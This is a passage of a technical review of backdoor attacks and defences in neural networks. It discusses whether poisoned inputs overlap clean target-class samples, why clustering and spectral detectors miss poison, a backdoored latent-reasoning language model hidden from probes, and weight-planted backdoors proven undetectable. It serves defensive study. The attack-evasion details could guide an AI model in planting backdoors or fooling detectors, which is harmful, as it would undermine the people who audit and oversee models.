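The other result is from Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where raising the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5% made both adaptive attacks easier to separate and less successful. Adaptive-Blend's silhouette score rose from 0.149 to 0.231 while its ASR fell from 87.9% to 53.9%. Adaptive-Patch's score rose from 0.050 to 0.254 while its ASR fell from 92.2% to 30.1%. BadNet and Blend were no less successful at the higher rate. Tajalli and colleagues compute the silhouette score on a two-dimensional projection, so it isn't comparable with Qi and colleagues' scores.

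Contradictory labels would explain this well. In Qi and colleagues' design, half of Adaptive-Blend's triggered training images and a third of Adaptive-Patch's get the target label. A network that assigned labels to new triggered images in those proportions would produce ASRs close to the observed 53.9% and 30.1%. With few examples, the network may instead memorise the individual images, so the stronger test-time trigger can dominate its predictions. This explanation is speculative, and the match may be a coincidence, because at the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 the ASRs were 90.6% and 66.7%.

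Training on correctly labelled triggered images doesn't by itself reduce the ASR. TaCT, the source-specific attack, includes as many of these images as payload samples, and its ASR stayed between 93.9% and 96.9% with 50 to 150 payload samples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* notes that WaNet and Dynamic also train on triggered images with true labels, equal to 20% and 10% of the data set, and their ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 92.3% and 85.0%. The difference may be that TaCT's labels follow a rule, while those of the adaptive attacks are random. However, TaCT also stays separated, so its high ASR could come from either the separation or the rule-based labels.

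Attacks that alter only target-class images avoid contradictory labels because every label stays correct. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, Narcissus, one such attack with an optimised trigger, had an ASR of 98.9% and a silhouette score of −0.007. It blended in better than either adaptive attack and succeeded more often. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) also shows that poisoned samples from a label-consistent attack scattered early in training and then merged into the target-class cluster, while Blend's samples formed their own cluster.

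These results are weaker than they look. As with *Wicked Oddities*, the overlap of correctly labelled training images is little evidence of where a triggered horse would fall. This kind of attack doesn't always blend in, since the label-consistent attack CL had a silhouette score of 0.40 in Qi and colleagues' tests. Narcissus also uses a trigger about three times stronger at test time than in training, and at the 0.3% rate its attack success was only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette.

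Tajalli and colleagues measure triggered test images with a version of the sliced Wasserstein distance computed along the directions the classifier uses to distinguish classes. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend's distance from benign samples was 2.10, about the same as Blend's 2.08. This doesn't establish that the overlap disappears at test time, because the measure seems to reflect mainly how far the trigger moves images away from their own classes, which any working backdoor has to do. The three attacks with an ASR below 70% had the smallest distances, between 0.77 and 1.15. When a trigger fails, the image stays near its own class and far from the target class, so a measure of distance from the target class should have given these attacks large values.

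An experiment to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of contradictory labels would need four models, trained with the same trigger and number of payload samples. Two would have consistent labels, and two would have contradictory labels from random regularization samples. In each pair, a loss term would pull triggered images and clean target-class images together in one model and push them apart in the other. Three of the four combinations have rough counterparts in existing work. Ordinary Blend has consistent labels and separation, Xia and colleagues' models have consistent labels and overlap, and Adaptive-Blend has contradictory labels and partial overlap.

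The evidence lacks a model trained with contradictory labels in which the experimenter deliberately keeps triggered inputs separate from clean target-class samples. If its ASR were close to Adaptive-Blend's, the labels would be responsible for the loss, and if it were close to Blend's, the overlap would be. The experimenter would have to measure the separation between clean target-class samples and triggered test images, because the ASR is computed on those images.

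Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours the random labels, rather than the blending itself, as the cause of the lower attack success. This may not help an attacker who can only supply data. If random labels are the only way to make an ordinary training run blend triggered inputs with clean target-class samples, that attacker loses attack success whatever the cause. Narcissus is the most promising exception so far.

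### The cost in clean accuracy

Hiding a backdoor could also make the model worse at its ordinary task. The feature-alignment attack in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* left a model with 75.6% clean accuracy and an ASR of 80.8%. In the paper's main experiments, the same network reached 91.2% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, and 90.5% with an ASR of 99.9% when attacked with BadNet. Compared with BadNet, hiding the backdoor seems to lower clean accuracy by about 15 points and ASR by about 19.

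However, the feature-alignment attack trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 200 in the main experiments. A ResNet-18 trained on the same short schedule for another attack in the paper reached 88.2% clean accuracy, while a ResNet-18 with an ordinary BadNet backdoor reached 94.4%. Short training may therefore account for several of the 15 points.

The attack also optimises for a different kind of overlap, between the features of each poisoned image and those of the same image before the change. As with *DEFEAT*, this objective conflicts with the attack itself, because a working backdoor has to keep the two apart at the last hidden layer. Pulling the features of triggered horses towards those of airplanes wouldn't create this conflict. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether blending in with the target class lowers attack success.

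Attacks that do try to blend in with the target class lose little clean accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' main tests, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch had clean accuracies of 91.6% and 91.5%, compared with 91.7% for Blend, 91.5% for BadNet and 92.0% for a clean model. This is unsurprising because regularization samples are ordinary training images with a small mark and a correct label.

The adaptive attacks reduce clean accuracy somewhat more on harder data sets with more poison. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-100, Tajalli and colleagues measured 71.8% for Adaptive-Blend and 70.9% for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 73.3% for a clean model, 72.4% for Blend and 72.9% for BadNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the adaptive attacks had 57.6% and 57.0%, and the clean model had 59.2%. Blend and BadNet also lost about a point there, so only about one point of the loss is specific to the adaptive attacks, and even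 that could be noise because each model was trained only once.

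## Whether blended samples are inseparable or only harder to find

When a defence removes none of an attack's poisoned samples, they may overlap with the clean ones, or the defence may have missed a gap between them. The adaptive attacks have a reputation for blending in largely because defences remove few of their poisoned samples, so it matters how often defences miss samples that are clearly separate.

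### Defences that miss a visible gap

In several tests by Qi and colleagues, a defense missed poisoned samples that were separable from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering removed none of the payload samples of Blend or ISSBA, although silhouette scores showed clear separation for both attacks and SPECTRE removed nearly all of them. Activation clustering also discarded no clean samples, so it apparently flagged no cluster in any class.

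K-means can miss a poisoned group that hardly overlaps the clean one, partly because it chooses the split that most reduces the average squared distance between samples and the centre of their cluster. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half reduces that quantity by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation along the cloud's widest direction. Separating out a poisoned share ε, whose centre lies at a distance D from the clean centre, reduces it by ε(1 − ε)D². With 150 payload samples in a class of 5,000, ε is about 3%, so k-means cuts the cloud in half unless D exceeds roughly 4.7σ. Yet two bell-shaped groups 4σ apart hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of 0.95.

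With 300 payload samples, the threshold drops to about 3.5σ. When Qi and colleagues used that many, activation clustering removed 85.3% of Blend's poison and SCAn removed 94.7%. Both had previously removed none. More poison may also have widened the gap. This explanation doesn't fit ISSBA, because activation clustering still removed none of its poison.

Averaging also hides how these defences fail, because each elimination rate is a mean over three runs. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the poison from CL and 33.1% from TaCT, while SCAn removed 66.7% from CL. In these cases, the defence probably found nearly all the poison in one or two runs and none in the others. If so, an elimination rate of a third suggests that the defence often failed to suspect the target class, not that two thirds of the poison overlapped with clean samples.

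On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT, none of which is designed to evade it. But activation clustering removed 84.8% of Blend's poison and 75.9% of Dynamic's, while discarding 6.9% and 3.4% of the clean data, respectively. SCAn removed 84.8% of Dynamic's poison. SPECTRE therefore probably examined the wrong class each time, as it seems to have done with Adaptive-Patch. The evidence of separation on GTSRB is weaker for TaCT, because only spectral signatures found the poison, and that method also discarded many clean samples.

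### How TaCT seemed to blend in

TaCT was an early case in which researchers failed to see a gap between triggered and clean samples and concluded that none existed. Tang and colleagues first tested ordinary attacks on GTSRB, putting the same trigger on 200 images from a single class and giving them the target label. The trained network assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When they put the trigger on images that belonged to no class, at least 98.7% received the target label. The trigger evidently determined the representation almost by itself, which explains why triggered images were separated from clean ones.

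TaCT breaks this dominance by also training the network on triggered images with correct labels. In one test, the network gave the target label to 97% of triggered source-class images and 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. The triggered images mixed with the clean target class in a two-dimensional projection, but SCAn still distinguished them.

Poisoned samples can appear blended with clean ones and still be separable. Suppose a class varies with a standard deviation of 10 in two directions and 1 in a third. Poisoned samples have the same distribution in the first two directions but are shifted by 5 units in the third. A plot of the first two directions shows complete overlap, although the total variation distance between the groups is 0.99. If 3% of the class is poisoned, the variance in the third direction rises only from 1 to about 1.7, compared with 100 in each of the other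 two. Spectral signatures therefore scores samples along the wrong direction, and k-means splits the class along one of the two high-variance directions.

SCAn and SPECTRE avoid this mistake by estimating how clean data vary and rescaling the space to match. The poison then lies 5 standard deviations from the clean centre, and nothing else in the class stands out as much. Qi and colleagues report that both methods removed all of TaCT's payload samples on CIFAR-10, and that the separation is also visible in an ordinary plot if the victim trains with standard data augmentation.

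The example also shows that a low silhouette score doesn't rule out separation, because the score uses unscaled distances. The score here would be roughly 0.05, lower than for either adaptive attack, even though the groups barely overlap. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch could therefore still leave a large gap between triggered and clean samples in some direction where clean samples vary little. SPECTRE should find such a gap, but its failure on these attacks is evidence against one only if it examined the target class.

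*TED++* (2025) describes a similar geometry in trained networks. Clean samples of a class fill a thin, curved sheet in the representation space, while poisoned samples gradually drift off the sheet and later rejoin the clean ones. The method builds on TED, a detector that follows an input through the layers and checks at each one how close it lies to clean samples. A nearest-neighbour test fails on Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend because distances between points become similar in high dimensions, so a point off the sheet can seem as close to clean samples as a point on it. *TED++* instead estimates a thin tube around each class's sheet and ranks inputs by their position relative to the tube's boundary.

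If this description is right, the adaptive attacks bring triggered inputs and clean target-class samples closer together in the later layers, but a defender who knows how the clean data is distributed can still find the poisoned samples in earlier layers.

### Training samples and test inputs

For the adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues measured separation on training samples with the weakened trigger, but measured the attack success rate (ASR) on test inputs with the full trigger. "High ASR with little separation" therefore combines results from two different groups of inputs.

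Test inputs may be more or less separated from clean target-class samples than the training samples are. In the two-number example, suppose that the weak trigger shifts the score by 2 and the full one by 4, and that the last hidden layer holds only the score. The total variation distance from clean target-class samples is then 0.68 for the training samples and 0 for the test inputs, so measuring the training samples overstates the separation at test time. Now suppose that the layer also holds a separate signal for the trigger's strength, which averages 2 standard deviations of its noise for the weak trigger and 4 for the full one. Along that signal alone, the distance is 0.68 in training and 0.95 at test time. A defender who measures only the training samples can't distinguish these two networks.

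The closest thing to a test-time measurement for Adaptive-Patch is STRIP's detection rate, which was 99% with the standard trigger. But STRIP blends the pixels of each input with other images, so two inputs with the same representation can behave differently after blending. Triggered and clean target-class inputs could therefore overlap completely at the last hidden layer even with a 99% detection rate.

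Xia and colleagues, who trained their networks to merge the groups, measured triggered test inputs and found much less separation there too. Their attacker controlled the training, so the result doesn't carry over to attacks that alter only the data. For the adaptive attacks, the simple experiment still missing is to compute a rescaled distance between clean target-class samples and test inputs that carry the full trigger and reach the target class.

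### Measuring influence on the output

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that backdoored models always differ from benign ones in their latent representations, and that attackers can fool detectors only because the usual measures, clustering and distance, are easy to manipulate. They assume that the defender receives a finished model and no data, clean or poisoned, and that the attacker controls all of the training.

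Their measure, the relative competition score, treats the network as two parts split at some layer. The first part produces a representation, and the second turns it into an answer. Let v_b be the representation of an input that the network assigns to class b, and v_k the representation of one that it assigns to class k. The score is the smallest β between 0 and 1 at which the second part assigns the mixture (1 − β)v_b + βv_k to class k. A high score means that v_b dominates the mixture, since the answer changes only after v_k makes up most of it.

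In a pilot test, Zhang and colleagues trained one benign and four backdoored networks on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 sets of ten images, one from each class, and replaced the target-class image with a triggered one when testing a backdoored network. Two classes of the benign model averaged 0.52 and 0.44. The target class averaged 0.65 with an ordinary patch trigger, 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch, and 0.17 with a trigger that changes from image to image. Ordinary patches thus produce representations that dominate others, while the more concealed attacks produce unusually weak ones.

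The two-number example helps interpret these numbers. If the split lies just before the final linear layer and there are two classes, the competition score is m_b/(m_b + m_k), where m_b and m_k are the margins by which each input gets its own answer. Average clean inputs have a margin of 2, so two of them give 0.5. A trigger that shifts the score by 6 leaves a source-class input with a margin of 4, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. A shift of 3 leaves a margin of 1 and gives 0.33. These values are close to the pilot's 0.65 and 0.35, but the pilot had ten classes and the match may be luck.

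However, a shift of 4 gives exactly 0.5, the same as a benign model, and the attack still succeeds 97.7% of the time. The relative competition score therefore detects triggers whose shift is too large or too small, not backdoors in general. With the network split at that position, the score also depends only on the network's outputs, so networks A and B would get identical scores even though one has complete separation in its last hidden layer and the other has none. If the split were at an earlier layer, the second part of the network would no longer be linear, and the score could distinguish more.

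The defender needs no data. For each class, an optimiser searches for a representation that the second part of the network assigns to that class, and then for another that also suppresses every other class. Zhang and colleagues calculate the scores from these two sets of representations, derive a series of indicators from the scores, and flag a model whose indicators fall outside the range for benign models.

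The tests covered more than 10,000 models, with 14 kinds of attack on four data sets. The detector's average true positive rate (the share of backdoored models flagged) was higher than that of seven other detectors, by 11.48% for attacks that leave labels correct and by 43.17% for attacks with a different trigger for each image. Against attacks designed to suppress latent separation, its rate averaged 99.98%.

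The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues describe two of these adaptive attacks, one with an added loss that makes latent representations similar and one with added losses that make them diverse. Both act on distances between representations. An attacker who knows the defence would instead train the triggered inputs to have ordinary competition scores, which lowers ASR by about two points in the two-number example. The results are strong evidence that detectors can find many attacks that defeat clustering. They don't establish that triggered inputs and clean target-class samples differ, because the comparison is between whole models.

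### A probe with labels

A defender who already knows which inputs are triggered can look for any difference between them and clean inputs. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* used this stronger test on language models that reason in hidden vectors. The attacker controls training and learns an input vector for a trigger word that steers the model's reasoning to a wrong answer. In the main experiments, the attack success rate was at least 99%, and accuracy on clean questions fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

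On a model with 3 billion parameters, the detectors' AUC depended on what the defender knew.

| Defender's knowledge | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the trigger | Distance from the centre | 0.001 |
| | k-means | 0.086 |
| | Direction of the output weights | 0.472 |
| A mixture of clean and triggered inputs | Activation clustering, best step | 0.978 |
| | Spectral method, best step | 0.999 |
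| Which inputs are triggered | Linear probe | 1.000 |

The two lowest values are far below chance, which is 0.5, although the paper describes them as near chance. An AUC of 0.001 means that the detector ranked almost every clean input as more suspicious than almost every triggered one, and reversing the ranking would give 0.999. Distance from the centre therefore separated the groups almost perfectly, but it failed as a defence because the clean inputs were the outliers, as in Tan and Shokri's DenseNet on traffic signs. This is probably because the attack compresses the triggered vectors into a tight group.

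In the smaller model, which has 124 million parameters, a spectral detector also relied on the wrong direction. On a set of true-or-false logic questions, its AUC was 0.992 when the ASR was 99.5%, but only 0.587 on a more strongly poisoned version of the model with an ASR of 100%. According to the paper, this happened because the main direction of variation had come to align with the difference between the two answers. A labelled probe still had an AUC of 1.0 on both versions.

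The experimenter then tried to hide the backdoor by adding a penalty that shrank the distance between triggered and clean vectors from 25.4 to 1.6, and by training the model against a probe. The attack success rate stayed at 99% or higher, and the AUC of a labelled probe stayed at 1.0. Shrinking the distance does little by itself to hide the backdoor from a linear probe, because the probe can rescale its weights.

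The probe's perfect AUC should also be checked on examples not used to fit it, a check the paper doesn't mention. The smaller model's vectors have 768 numbers, more than enough for a flat boundary to separate two random groups of 200 points perfectly. Given the spectral method's high AUCs, the groups probably do differ, but those AUCs don't show that the difference remained after the two attempts to hide it.

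The paper's formal proposition shows only that a triggered input is separated from a clean one that gets a different answer. A clean input that correctly gets the attacker's answer lies on the same side of the boundary as the triggered input, so the proposition doesn't establish whether those two differ.

Some experiments bear on that question more than others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which solves arithmetic word problems, the attacker's answer is −(a + 7919), where a is the correct answer. Few school problems have an answer in that range, so hardly any clean input shares an answer with a triggered one, and a probe may need only the answer to tell them apart. This would explain why the probe also had an AUC of 1.0 on the model's output scores.

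The logic questions are more informative because the trigger flips "true" to "false" and vice versa. An ideal attack could move triggered "true" questions to where clean "false" ones lie, and triggered "false" questions to where clean "true" ones lie. If both answers were equally common, the triggered and clean populations would then have the same distribution, and a probe would do no better than chance. The attacks didn't achieve this even when trained against the probe. This is evidence that overlap is hard to reach, but it comes from two penalties on one small model, and Xia and colleagues came much closer to overlap by pulling triggered inputs directly towards the target class.

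### Looking outside the backdoored representation

Overlap in one network's last hidden layer doesn't prevent a defender from using other information. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) analyzes detection without reference to any layer. It describes a task as the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and defines backdoor distance as the total variation distance between a benign model's task and the backdoored model's task. This distance is the largest difference between the two tasks in the average value of any function with outputs between 0 and 1.

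If triggered images never occur naturally, the backdoor distance is the share of triggered inputs in the attacker's distribution. The distance doesn't depend on how the hidden layers arrange samples, so merging the triggered and clean clusters leaves it unchanged. To reduce it, an attacker has to make triggered inputs resemble natural ones and also make the model's outputs on them resemble a benign model's. According to the paper, most existing stealthy attacks did only one of these and barely lowered the distance. The paper also reports that backdoors with a smaller distance were harder to detect across four data sets and six detectors, and it presents an attack that reduces the distance. Merging the clusters may therefore barely change how detectable a backdoor is overall, but an attacker can make it harder to detect by reducing the distance.

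The paper's definition of a backdoor requires that a benign model not assign the triggered input to the target class, since otherwise replacing a horse with a photograph of an airplane would count as a trigger. A benign model therefore already separates triggered horses from real airplanes. On CIFAR-10, a clean network labels about 92% of airplanes correctly. If the trigger hardly affects it, it labels perhaps 1% of triggered horses as airplanes. The total variation distance between the two groups of images is then at least 0.91, no matter how well the backdoored network merges them. By this definition, triggered inputs can be inseparable from the target class only inside a particular network.

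A defence can look for poisoned samples using a network that the attacker didn't poison. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The method scores each training image by how unlikely its label is under CLIP. A triggered horse labelled "airplane" gets a high score because CLIP still classifies it as a horse. Poisoned images with correct labels pass this test, so the method also flags images that the suspect network learns unusually quickly. It then retrains the network on the images that look clean and makes it unlearn the others.

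On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the defence cut the average ASR over 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. ASR still fell to 0.7% with a version of CLIP that had only 7.5% accuracy, so the retraining probably accounts for part of the drop. The 11 attacks did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. Their payload samples carry false labels, as those of other attacks do, so hiding them from the victim's own network should give little protection against this defence. Triggers that resemble the target class to a clean model, such as Grond's, are a more serious problem for it.

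In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare training samples by their influence on the model's parameters instead of by their representations. They acknowledge that recent strong attacks easily break the separation of representations, but they report that silhouette scores were 122% higher on average in influence space.

The way training updates weights suggests why this could work. A sample changes a layer's weights by an amount that depends on the layer's input and on the error signal that reaches it. At the final linear layer, two samples with the same representation and label have the same influence, so influence can't distinguish them there. At earlier layers their inputs may still differ, in which case their influence differs too. Influence can thus reveal a difference that the network discards on the way to the last hidden layer. Xia and colleagues'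 attack, which targeted only the last layer, left such a difference in earlier layers.

### Separate samples and suspicious samples

A defender who finds two groups in a class still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted images of hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled. Networks trained on them were more likely to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them.

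An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ImageNet classifier trained on unaltered pictures answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a photograph. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". Even if images of cats in hats form a cluster completely separate from other cats, the cluster alone doesn't show whether an attacker planted those images or they occur naturally in the data.

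A labelled probe can show whether triggered and clean samples differ, but a defender doesn't have the labels, which limits what stronger measurements can achieve. Each unsupervised defence replaces the labels with an assumption, such as that poison forms a smaller cluster, lies further from the centre or comes from a model that behaves unlike benign ones. In the misses on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and in the reversed rankings in the language model, the samples were separate but the assumption was wrong.

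Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which ties detection to the attack's success. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To estimate this for the red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's feature first.

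The adaptive attacks may violate this assumption as well. Adaptive-Blend uses equal numbers of payload and regularization samples, so an extra triggered image is as likely to weaken the link to the target class as to strengthen it. The stronger test-time trigger never appears in the training data, so the defender can't measure its strength from that data.

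## Backdoors written directly into the weights

The strong-signal and shortcut explanations of separation both assume that the network trains on triggered images with false labels. An attacker who writes the backdoor into the weights, or plants it in the random numbers that training starts from, doesn't need such images. Every training image is clean, so training can't create a poisoned cluster, and a defence that inspects the training data won't find one. If triggered inputs still separate from the target class in such a network, poisoned training can't be the cause.

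### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a two-class classifier for a client. The company is supposed to run an agreed training algorithm that includes some random choices. A dishonest company instead runs an algorithm that returns a classifier and a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a tiny advantage over guessing. The tester can only submit inputs and read the answers in the black-box version of this definition, and also sees the weights in the white-box version.

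This definition concerns the classifier and doesn't require triggered inputs to resemble clean ones. It does require them to be rare among natural inputs, because otherwise the backdoor would cause errors in ordinary testing. If an honest classifier ignores the trigger, the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the backdoored classifier contains nearly all triggered inputs and almost no natural ones, so the total variation distance between triggered and natural inputs is close to 1. Total variation takes every possible test into account, including tests that nobody could run in practice, and cryptography prevents a tester without the key from finding that set.

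One construction uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The classifier reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature. A checking routine runs beside the ordinary classifier and overrides its answer when the signature is valid. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so queries can't reveal this backdoor. But a defender who reads the weights can find the routine and use it to recognise every triggered input. At least one value inside the network therefore separates triggered from clean inputs perfectly. Whether the last hidden layer shows the difference depends on where the override happens, as in the two networks that compute the same function.

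The white-box construction uses a network with one hidden layer, and only the output layer is trained. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. The dishonest company uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Moving an input along that direction shifts every cosine by half a turn, which flips the sign of every hidden unit and therefore the answer. If certain lattice problems (a standard basis for cryptography) are hard, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones.

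Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this rules out detection by the spectral methods of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues. Those methods examine the overall spread of values, which looks ordinary even though the hidden pattern makes values bunch near evenly spaced points along the secret direction.

Someone who has a few triggered inputs can nevertheless separate them easily. In the hidden layer, which here is the penultimate layer, a triggered input's representation is almost exactly the negative of its clean copy's. In a wide network of this type, the average product of two clean inputs' hidden values approximates a similarity score that falls towards zero with distance but never below it. A triggered input therefore has zero or negative similarity to every clean input, including members of the target class. The sign only stands out from the noise when the clean inputs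 are fairly similar to the triggered input's clean copy, but a defender with ordinary data would have many of those. The best available guarantee for the model therefore holds even though triggered inputs point the opposite way from clean ones.

### A hidden near-collision

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct a backdoor that works the other way round. The altered input ends up next to its clean original. The construction has four steps:

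1. The first layer multiplies the input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a random matrix A. The result has only m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
2. The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, and draws A at random from the matrices for which Az is almost zero.
3. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z land on almost the same point after the first layer, whatever x is.
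4. The later layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so the two inputs stay close together all the way to the output.

The attacker's matrix looks like an honestly generated one because honestly generated matrices also have vectors z for which every entry of Az is close to zero. For a given z, each of the m entries of Az is normally distributed with standard deviation √n, so it falls within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small. About 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible vectors meet this condition for all m entries, which is more than one once κ exceeds roughly 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). An honest network therefore already contains a near-collision, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where one is. The only trace the attacker's procedure leaves is a slight bias towards matrices with many such vectors.

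The main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the full descriptions of the honest and the backdoored model, weights included, by a quantity of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This holds against tests of any running time, whereas the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues covers only efficient ones. The theorem also bounds the backdoor's strength, which is the ratio of the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can find to the distance between the outputs for x and x + z. The strength grows like 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the amount the later layers can distort distances. For 10,000 input numbers compressed to 100, the distance bound is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁷ before the division for distortion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The claim about outsiders again assumes that lattice problems are hard.

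The demonstration uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into an embedding rather than a class label. An embedding is a vector, and similar pictures are meant to have vectors that are close together. A linear classifier applied to these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network was still useful despite its restrictions. The embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot.

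The theorem gives little information about a network of this size, which compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is only about 0.02. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual total variation distance for such settings to future work. Their test of a single layer with 100 inputs is more impressive, because the planted vector gave an Az of length 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that three search algorithms found was between 0.03 and 0.13. The theorem doesn't apply at such extreme settings, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find the planting.

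The construction shows that a network's first layer can remove almost all trace of a change to the input, and that this need not be detectable from the weights. This counts against the idea that a network must carry evidence of an altered input through to its last layer.

However, the construction isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because adding z doesn't change the predicted class. If x is a horse, x + z gets almost the same output as x, so the network still classifies it as a horse. The construction gives the attacker a hidden invariance, meaning that two inputs can differ in every pixel and still get almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such pairs could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. The attacker can't use z to disguise a horse as an airplane, because z is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and adding it to a picture of an airplane only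 makes that picture noisier.

The first layer also has to stay frozen, and the later layers may not compress their input. This excludes an ordinary classifier that ends in ten scores, so the demonstration uses embeddings. The near-collision would survive a compressing layer, since such a layer doesn't push nearby points far apart. But compression creates other collisions, and the proof that outsiders can't find a collision would fail.

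### A direction the network already uses

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* plants a backdoor that does switch classes in two image networks, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. Any network that distinguishes deer from horses must have a direction in its hidden layers that separates them. The attacker estimates this direction from a clean, trained network and increases the weights' variation along it, so that moving in that direction affects the answer more. They then compute a faint pattern that pushes source-class images along the direction. Only the output layer's weights differ from the clean network's.

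The experiments cover 16 combinations of network, source class and target class, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 85% and 100%. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points or less, but by 9 points in the worst case. The triggered images also fooled the clean network to some extent (middle columns).

| Network and data | Source → target | ASR, clean network | ASR, backdoored network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Minimum distance from target class |
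|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | deer → horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% | 0.30 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% | 0.61 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% | 0.04 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | truck → car | 80% | 90% | 95% → 94% | 0.15 |
| ViT, blood cells | basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% | 0.99 |

The lower bounds in the last column follow from the paper's other results, because it doesn't measure how far triggered images lie from clean target-class images inside the network. The only distributional distance it reports is between triggered images and their originals in an unrelated network, as an estimate of how visible the trigger is. Because only the output layer changed, every image has the same representation in the clean and the backdoored network. We can therefore use the clean network's output layer to test how well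 those representations separate triggered images from real target-class images. It assigns 64% of triggered deer to "horse", compared with about 94% of real horses if horses are as easy to classify as the average class. Under that assumption, the total variation distance between the representations of triggered deer and real horses is at least 0.30.

For the blood cells, the bound is close to its maximum. The clean output layer classifies almost no triggered basophils as eosinophils, although it recognises nearly all real eosinophils. Triggered and clean target-class cells are therefore almost completely separated at the penultimate layer, even without poisoned training. A defender with some labelled clean images could probably expose triggered inputs by fitting a new output layer to the same features and checking where its predictions differ from the old layer's.

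The attacker left the feature extractor alone and enlarged the region that counts as "eosinophil", much as the mode-mixture attack does. Triggered cells therefore don't need to come near real eosinophils, which explains the separation. This result depends on where the attacker made the change, so it doesn't show that every backdoor written into the weights must cause separation. For cars disguised as trucks, the lower bound on the distance is only 0.04, which leaves room for considerable overlap, though the actual distance may be much larger. The procedure for computing the trigger rewards movement along the chosen direction, limited only by how visible the pattern may be, so some triggered images may also overshoot the target class.

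A weaker planted change should be harder to find in the weights, but weakening it far enough lowers the attack success rate (ASR). In an experiment on blood cells with ResNet18, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the ASR from 24% to 97%, while clean accuracy held steady at 98.2%. At a strength of 1, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 80.7%. This trade-off between ASR and how hard the change is to find is different from the one between ASR and overlap with the target class.

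The claim that the weights look like those of a clean network is only a conjecture here. The proof for random networks assumes normally distributed weights and a random secret direction, but in this case the weights come from training and a defender can estimate the direction. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for trained image classifiers. Its attack adds random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers along with the backdoor. If sparse principal component analysis, a standard statistical problem, is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from the same network with only the noise added. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that nobody would naturally produce a trained network with added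 noise. The proof doesn't rule out that a defender could detect the noise itself.

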